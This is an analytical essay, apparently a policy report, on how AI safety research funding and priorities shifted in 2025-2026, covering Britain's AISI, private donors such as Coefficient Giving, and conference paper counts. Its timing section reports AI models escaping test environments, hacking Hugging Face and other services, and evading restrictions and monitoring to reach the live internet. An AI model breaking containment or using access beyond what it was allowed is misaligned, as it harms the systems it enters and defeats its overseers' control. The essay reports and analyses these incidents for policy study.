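Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly removed bias from AISI's remit. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. His case is strong because these harms had already happened, whereas many of the dangers that AISI studies are still predictions. Kyle's best answer is that one institute can't do everything and that expertise in biological weapons is hard to find outside government. That is a fair reason to divide the work, but only if somebody else has the money to study bias.

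The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, was more worried about the work AISI was taking on. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, welcomed the prospect of AISI investigating the risks of using AI in defence, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would lead to military systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships".

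AISI lacks that insulation. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed. The institute's review process, which includes outside reviewers, makes it harder for a company to steer a particular grant. It does less to protect the institute's model testing, because a company can decline to take part.

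Khlaaf's broader argument is about the term "AI safety". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) begins with how engineers judge a dangerous machine. Somebody first decides how much risk is acceptable, and engineers then estimate the machine's risk and compare the two. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped invent risk analysis, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to risks people accept in daily life. Starr also thought that in a democracy the technologist should estimate the risk and leave the decision to others.

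Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers and AI safety organisations have taken over both jobs and borrowed engineering terms such as "safety case". A safety case is traditionally an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If nobody has set a limit, a company can publish a "safety case" without showing that its system meets one. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". They think talk of extinction and of an arms race with China has made it easier to put unreliable AI into weapons and infrastructure, so restoring "Safety" to the British institute's name would not satisfy them.

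They are right that test results are useful only if there is a limit to compare them against. If AISI finds that a model helps a novice with a third of the steps in making a pathogen, somebody has to decide whether a third is too much.

Their history is too kind to the nuclear industry, though, since the Atomic Energy Commission licensed large reactors with untested emergency cooling. Numerical limits also require a reliable estimate of the risk, and the Lewis panel doubted that anyone had one for reactors. The risk is even harder to estimate for a model that people use for thousands of purposes. Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that an army should not rely on a system whose risk nobody can estimate, and for weapons that seems right. But it is no reason to stop studying loss of control, which might happen on a company's own computers before any army buys the system.

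### What the companies study and withhold

AI companies can study things that outsiders can't, because they have the unreleased models and the training records. They also choose which questions to study. Resolution's founders argue that most safety research inside the companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical.

Empirical work here means training a model in a certain way and testing whether it misbehaves less. The results can improve the next product, so a company has good reason to pay for them. But a model that behaves well in tests may still misbehave during a month-long task that nobody tested. Resolution wants theories that would give researchers grounds for confidence in such cases.

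One example is a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge who couldn't solve the problem alone decides which argument is better. Researchers would like to prove that, with enough training, debate makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare. Resolution points out that even if game theory shows the safe outcome is stable once both systems reach it, ordinary training might never get them there. Finding out requires a theory of how these systems learn. Another group of researchers is working on that, and Resolution wants to put the two groups in the same building.

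Resolution has an interest in saying that companies neglect this work, because it competes with them for staff and needs to persuade donors that they aren't doing enough of it. But Irving has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI gave a similar reason for its grant to the Alignment Project, saying that it wanted to support conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside the leading companies.

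Resolution's researchers gave up easy access to the companies' models, and a view of how the companies train them, to stay independent. They expect some of the best models to stay private for long periods, and they think companies may refuse to share them with outsiders who can't protect them from theft. Preventing theft is a decent reason for secrecy, but it may leave a company's own staff as the only people able to check its claims. The founders' other reason for staying outside was "We might need to yell". They think that if their research finds only obstacles to making AI safe, it will be easier to say so loudly from outside.

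Commercial pressure can also redirect a company's money. In July 2026, during a test, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes the scrutiny that followed. In September, OpenAI announced the US$1 billion commitment in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. It covers subsidised access to OpenAI's own cybersecurity products, along with training and technical support for organisations that run essential services. This may well prevent attacks, but it isn't research into why the agent broke in. It probably also costs OpenAI less than a billion dollars, since the company spends little to discount its own software.

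OpenAI and Anthropic have similarly offered Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government is putting in £100 million. The credits will give the laboratory a reason to prefer questions that those models can help answer.

Governments also put pressure on the companies. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. AISI went 17 days without access to the models it most needed to test. It has no legal power to demand a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could change that. British ministers had not turned against the institute, and a month later they promised it more money.

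### A few people with a great deal of money

Coefficient Giving expects to commit nearly three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025. It gives two main reasons. Its staff think AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years. They also expect other donors to bring a lot of new money, and think the field will need experienced organisations to spend it well.

The foundation is also making faster decisions and larger grants. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, the foundation approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, took six weeks. Resolution says $52 million of that depends on hiring and on how much computing power it needs. Redwood Research, which studies how to control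 AI systems that might be working against their users, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three.

Those three large grants total about $298 million, nearly 30 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. Resolution received more than four times as much as the Alignment Project's whole fund. That fund was shared by 60 projects, chosen in a competition among more than 800 applicants. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now.

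The obvious criticism is that a few donors decide which questions researchers study. Besides choosing among applications, Coefficient Giving encourages organisations to propose bigger plans, and its staff try to create organisations they think should exist. If they are wrong about how soon powerful AI will arrive or which research will help, the mistake will affect much of the field. Researchers who want their next grant may also hesitate to point out the mistake, much as Kempner's interviewees avoided topics that had got colleagues into trouble.

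The foundation does, however, fund theorists, forecasters and critics of the companies, and only one of its AI teams plans specifically for powerful AI in the next few years. Resolution exists to pursue several approaches that its founders think the companies neglect. A committee might have chosen more cautiously, but it would have taken longer, and speed matters if the danger is close. The best remedy for concentrated funding is probably more large donors, and the Resolution grant includes a small budget for other groups' research.

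The OpenAI Foundation could become an even larger donor. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, so giving away 1 percent a year would exceed Coefficient Giving's AI safety total for 2026. It had approved $1 billion of grants for its various causes in the previous eight months, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report based on the New York Times. One of its three priority programmes, "AI Resilience", supports practical technical ways to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. The foundation has a conflict of interest similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's, because it controls an AI developer and nearly all its wealth depends on that developer's success.

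### What private money does to a swing

If the American government closed CAISI, Coefficient Giving could cover the center's budget with about 1 percent of its AI safety grants this year. Firearm researchers never had a comparable private funder, and even stem cell scientists at rich universities needed a few years to replace federal money. Private funding for AI safety grew fastest in 2025 and 2026, while American officials were dropping the word "safety" and mocking people who worry about AI.

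Coefficient Giving was responding to the technology and to the money it expected from other donors. It doesn't say that it was making up for government hostility, so the protection its funding provided was partly luck. A donor can pay testers, but unlike a government, it can't give them secret intelligence about weapons or order a company to hand over a model.

A shortage of people also limits what new money can achieve. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting experienced researchers whom other new groups need. Britain's own institute has already lost much of the expertise it had gathered to an organisation funded by a foreign foundation.

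A donor can also change direction faster than a government because no legislature has to vote on it. If Coefficient Giving returned to its 2025 level of funding, the field would lose about $650 million a year, more than seven times AISI's budget. Another risk is that some donors' wealth is in AI shares. Resolution expects a great deal of money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic sells shares to the public. A fall in share prices could shrink those gifts just as the companies were cutting their own research. That would matter less if AI development also slowed, but share prices can fall while the models keep improving.

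Private donors can replace lost government grants much more easily for some subjects than for others. A researcher who loses a grant for studying loss of control over AI can apply to several wealthy donors, but one who studies biased hiring software has fewer other funders to try, because AISI has ruled the subject out and Coefficient Giving is mainly preparing for far more powerful AI.

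## Whether politics or the technology changed what AI safety researchers study

Researchers who study biased hiring software now have fewer funders to apply to than researchers who study cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Politics is an obvious possible cause, because the British institute dropped bias from its remit and the American one dropped the word "safety" from its name within a few months of each other. But AI models also became much better at hacking over the same period, and in 2026 some of them broke into computers they had no permission to enter. Either of these technical developments could have changed the research without any political change.

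### What each explanation predicts

If political pressure caused the shift, it should have begun after Trump took office in January 2025. It should appear in official documents almost at once, then in grants, and in published papers perhaps a year later. It should also affect only some topics. American officials have complained of "censorship" and called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, but they want work on cyberattacks and weapons. Research on loss of control should therefore decline along with research on bias.

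An earlier swing went the other way in 2023, when the American and British governments each founded an AI safety institute, giving official backing to people who worry about AI. If that backing influenced researchers, safety research should have started growing quickly in 2023 or 2024.

If the models' new abilities caused the shift, safety research should pick up after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, in every country where researchers can use such models. Research on loss of control should grow as models become able to work alone for long periods.

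If incidents drive what researchers study, research on a problem should rise suddenly after an incident exposes it, as research on stuck valves did after Three Mile Island. The effect of incidents is hard to separate from the effect of improving AI abilities, since a model can't break into a company until it is good enough at hacking.

### What researchers published

AI researchers present much of their work at a few large annual conferences, so accepted papers are the easiest thing to count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses keywords to find papers on safety, bias, privacy and transparency at six conferences. A paper can count under more than one topic.

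| Year | Security and safety | Share of the four topics | Fairness and bias | Share of the four topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 276 | 25.2% | 212 | 19.4% |
| 2024 | 521 | 35.4% | 408 | 27.8% |
| 2025 | 641 | 36.5% | 462 | 26.3% |

Work on safety and work on bias both nearly doubled in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and both grew more slowly in 2025. Safety's share of the total rose by about one percentage point that year and bias's fell by one and a half, a small change for a year in which two governments changed their official wording.

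Silva (2026) defined safety more narrowly in *Whose Safety?*, focusing on the misuse of highly capable systems and on systems that don't do what their makers intend. A language model sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Ethics papers, which include work on bias and privacy, stayed at 5 to 7 percent, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. The number of ethics papers still nearly quadrupled over the period, largely because the conferences grew.

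Very few of these papers are mainly about the dangers governments talk about. Of 2,182 safety papers, Silva found 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous abilities, 2 on control and 1 on biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Some of that work is relevant to loss of control, because a researcher who wants to catch a model lying may well start with interpretability. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and company reports, where institutes and companies often publish their tests.

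Bias still looks like a leading subject under a broader definition. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched papers from the main conferences for keywords and found that false information and discrimination were the biggest safety topics through 2025. Malicious uses came third, with far fewer papers. They also searched the documents that leading American and Chinese developers published about their models from 2022 to 2025. Discrimination was a main concern from the start, while cyberattacks and weapons gained attention in the last two years of that period.

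Very few counts of research papers include 2026. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) covers a small annual workshop on trustworthy language technology, where papers on machine ethics and safety rose from three in 2025 to nine in 2026, while papers on fairness and bias fell from seven to six. So few papers from one workshop are weak evidence of a wider change. *Whose fairness?* (2026) lists 692 papers on AI bias, only 32 of them from 2026, but its data collection ended before the year was over.

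A more basic weakness of paper counts is that they leave out projects that failed to get funding or that researchers were too nervous to propose. There also seems to be no comparable count of grants by topic, and companies publish only part of what they study.

### Two groups that seldom write together

Political pressure could change the mix of research more easily if the same people worked on safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate safety and ethics researchers are. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard irrelevant matches. That left 6,442 papers: 2,874 with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords and 609 with both. They then drew a network of everyone who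 had written at least two of these papers, linking people who had worked together.

In that network, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one group, compared with about half if people had paired off at random. But the calculation seems to leave out authors whose papers had mixed keywords, who made up 51 percent of the network.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the groups depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors from one group to the other. Little of this concentration is specific to the two groups, though. Most networks of co-authors have a few very well-connected people, and the figure was still 53 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random.

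The study gives one figure for the whole period and lacks the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences, so it can't show whether the gap widened after the American swing. The study does make it less likely that political pressure led researchers to switch topics, because few bias researchers have colleagues who could bring them into work on biological weapons. Scientists are also reluctant to change topics even for a lot of money, so pressure would more plausibly change who gets hired.

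### What specialists already wanted

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 technical research areas from one to five, both for importance and for how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a score out of 25. Research into how new abilities emerge as models grow scored highest (21.25), followed by tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (20.22), tests for deception and related behaviour (20.19), monitoring of AI agents (19.70) and tests for hacking ability (19.13).

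Respondents answered between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025, but the organisers had chosen the topics in 2024. The highest-ranked topics closely resemble the priorities that governments announced later, so politicians are very unlikely to have forced those priorities on researchers.

Bias could not have ranked first, though, because the organisers deliberately left out research on social factors and defined importance as reducing the risk of harms that kill more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and only three of them rated the importance of the top-ranked area.

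### Timing

The swing of 2025 came too late to have started the growth in safety papers. In Silva's count, their share had already risen from 1.5 percent in 2023 to 4 percent in 2024. A third of the 2025 papers were also submitted before the swing, because they came from AAAI and ICLR, two of the ten conferences, which had stopped taking submissions in 2024.

ChatGPT's release and the official enthusiasm for AI safety in 2023 both fit the timing better, but they came about a year apart, which is too close for annual counts to separate their effects. ChatGPT better explains the content of the papers. Between 2020 and 2025, interpretability and similar work fell from 56 to 33 percent of safety papers, while work on attacking, defending and restraining models rose from 18 to 60 percent. Researchers need a capable chatbot for some of this work, such as testing whether it will explain how to build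 a bomb.

Events in 2026 help to separate the effects of AI's abilities on research from the effects of incidents. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that every major AI lab had disclosed cyber incidents. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after the company accidentally gave them internet access during testing.

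In early August OpenAI slowed the release of another model, Astra, because of its hacking ability. Astra had played no part in the July break-in, so OpenAI was mainly responding to what the model could do, although it was surely more nervous than it had been in June. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). That makes direct political pressure less likely, but the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models two months earlier, and OpenAI had certainly noticed.

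Later that month OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks and used the time to strengthen its test environments and monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that more capable models are riskier to develop and test, even inside the company.

An incident caused the pause in September. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web during a training task got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then paused training, evaluation and most tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system again. In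 October it went further and stopped letting its frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

The September incident exposed the problem of how to contain a model during training and led one company to work on it. But one company's repairs don't show that the field changed what it studied, and none of these events can explain papers from 2025 or earlier. Smaller incidents might explain some of those papers. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. But the database covers all kinds of harm and relies heavily on the English-language press, so it is a poor guide to what worried researchers.

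### Places without the American swing

International figures are weak evidence that politics did serious damage. American papers on responsible AI, which covers all four of the index's topics, fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while Chinese papers rose from 322 to 812. But European papers fell in both years without a comparable political swing, and China was also pulling ahead in AI research generally. The American figure fell by exactly half, so it's worth checking whether the index changed how it counts countries. The index also doesn't divide each country's papers by topic, so it can't show whether Americans stopped studying bias while others continued.

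Official priorities are easier to compare. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, singles out four dangers: biological, chemical and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, although companies must also consider risks to fundamental rights. The EU had passed a broad AI law the year before and had not turned against people who worry about AI. Its priorities were still much the same as those of the specialists in the survey, which suggests that the technology explains them better than politics does.

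Manipulation is an exception. OpenAI clearly narrowed its safety framework in April 2025, three months into the new American policy, by removing persuasion from the dangers it covers. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now deal with persuasion through its usage rules or treat it as a matter for society and regulators. Politics may have made the decision to remove persuasion easier, but the timing alone can't prove it.

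The comparison with Europe is also imperfect. The United States makes most of the technology, and European officials worry about many of the same American models and read the same research. Even if Europe's politics are calmer, it may be copying American priorities, which would make it a poor control.

### Whether only the targeted topics lost ground

Conference papers show no obvious sign that politics has hurt research on bias. The number of papers on fairness and bias grew by 13 percent in 2025, compared with 14 percent for transparency and explainability, the most similar field and one that politicians had mostly left alone. Papers on privacy grew by 33 percent and papers on safety by 23 percent. If fear is driving researchers away from bias, the effect could take another year or two to appear in these counts.

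Research on loss of control also received more support than the political explanation predicts. Private donors increased their funding for it, and companies put more work into containing their models. The models' new abilities and the incidents of 2026 explain this much better than politics does.

Politics is by far the best explanation for the selective changes at the public institutes. The British institute's remit no longer included bias, and the American institute's mission no longer included "AI safety", but both still covered cyberattacks and biological weapons. Nobody had solved the problem of biased AI by early 2025, and no new discovery had made it less important. Politics had less effect on the wider field, much of which gets its money and research questions elsewhere.

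### No full reversal yet

Loss of control is the subject that has come closest to a reversal. "Model control" appeared on the American government's agenda in October 2026, after that year's incidents, while the same president was still in office, so a subject can apparently return without a change of government.

Official support for research on bias has not returned in Britain or the United States. If a later government restored it, and grants and hiring in bias research then recovered, the case for a political cause would be much stronger. Paper counts alone might be weak evidence, because they never fell very far.

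### The same work under another name

Some of the apparent change may be relabelling. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, published a study of "technical safety research" at AI companies. The expert survey, which some of its staff helped to run, appeared in May 2025 and covered many of the same subjects, including alignment, control and interpretability, under the name "AI reliability and security". This may have been a sensible description, because the survey also covered protecting models from theft, but the timing suggests that politics may have influenced the choice.

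Companies change their words too. They have settled on "pacing" for slowing or pausing their work, a term that Axios calls more anodyne.

Relabelling can distort keyword counts of papers, as it can counts of grants. Stanford HAI avoids this by counting safety and security together, but its count then can't show a real shift from one to the other, such as from stopping models deceiving their makers to stopping thieves copying the models.

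Counts of safety research also depend on how safety is defined. Silva found that, of the papers in both collections, Roytburg and Miller had classed 1,882 as safety. The new method put only 27 percent of these under safety, with 31 percent under reliability and 32 percent under ordinary machine learning. The two methods agreed on 81 percent of the ethics papers.

A better check would follow individual researchers as the vocabulary changes. It would start with everyone who published at least two papers on deceptive models before 2025 and collect what they published in 2025 and 2026. After removing "safety", "security" and "reliability" from the abstracts, it would compare the experiments and the earlier work cited in the two sets of papers. If the same people are running the same experiments, only the label has changed. Different experiments would mean that their research has changed too.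 If most of them have stopped publishing and newcomers are writing the security papers, one group has replaced another, which a simple count would not show.

Comparing each researcher's grant applications with the resulting papers would also help. Because officials read the applications and colleagues read the papers, a project about "security" in the application and "safety" in the paper was probably relabelled for the funder. The same comparison for European researchers would show whether the new words were just becoming fashionable everywhere.

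### What should count as AI safety

How far AI safety has moved away from bias depends on whether bias was ever part of it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines the field as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On this definition, a study of racist hiring software belongs in the same field as a study of biological weapons. The paper points out that the two kinds of harm often have the same cause. For example, a language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text that contained both.

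Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects more to the field's vocabulary. Engineers in older industries treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its managers, operators and regulators, whereas AI researchers mostly test the model. Suppose a hospital buys an AI that reads 99 scans out of 100 correctly. The AI is fairly reliable, but patients' safety also depends on whether anyone notices the one it gets wrong. If the hospital then dismisses half its radiologists because the AI is so accurate, it creates a danger that tests of the model won't detect. Researchers who define safety by test scores will not see the staffing decision as a safety question.

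Silva's figures fit this complaint. Only 11 percent of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers, and about 1 percent study people directly. Silva argues that the field's idea of catastrophe leaves out Black people in particular, and found no safety abstract that names Black communities. This is partly because the sorting rules sent most work on social bias to ethics. But Silva also found studies showing that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English, and these appeared as ethics research even though such filters are a common safety measure.

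Researchers also neglect some harms unrelated to discrimination. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard found 10 on cognitive and mental health, and none on people losing skills because they rely on AI. They suspect researchers prefer harms that regulators punish or that a test can spot in a single answer, and that universities copy AI companies' priorities. They admit these explanations rest heavily on their own impressions. If they are right, researchers would neglect some subjects under any government, for ordinary commercial and academic reasons.

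Defenders of a narrower field give a practical reply that Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. Engineers can't easily turn a demand for justice into a change in how they train a model, but a test for hacking ability gives them something definite to fix. O'Brien and colleagues similarly left out social research to cover technical work in more detail. Specialists who share methods can check one another's results, and they will probably get more done than a group that studies everything that might go wrong with AI.

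Some people fear that a wider field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would still prioritize them whenever that prevented the most harm, but not automatically. This principle is reasonable but very hard to apply, because court cases and statistics document discrimination, while nobody has a trusted estimate of the chance of losing control of an AI. A funder who insisted on evidence would nearly always fund work on discrimination, but one who multiplied a small guessed probability by eight billion lives would nearly always fund work on catastrophes.

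Separate budgets would avoid that argument, provided that both exist, which is not clear for bias research in Britain.
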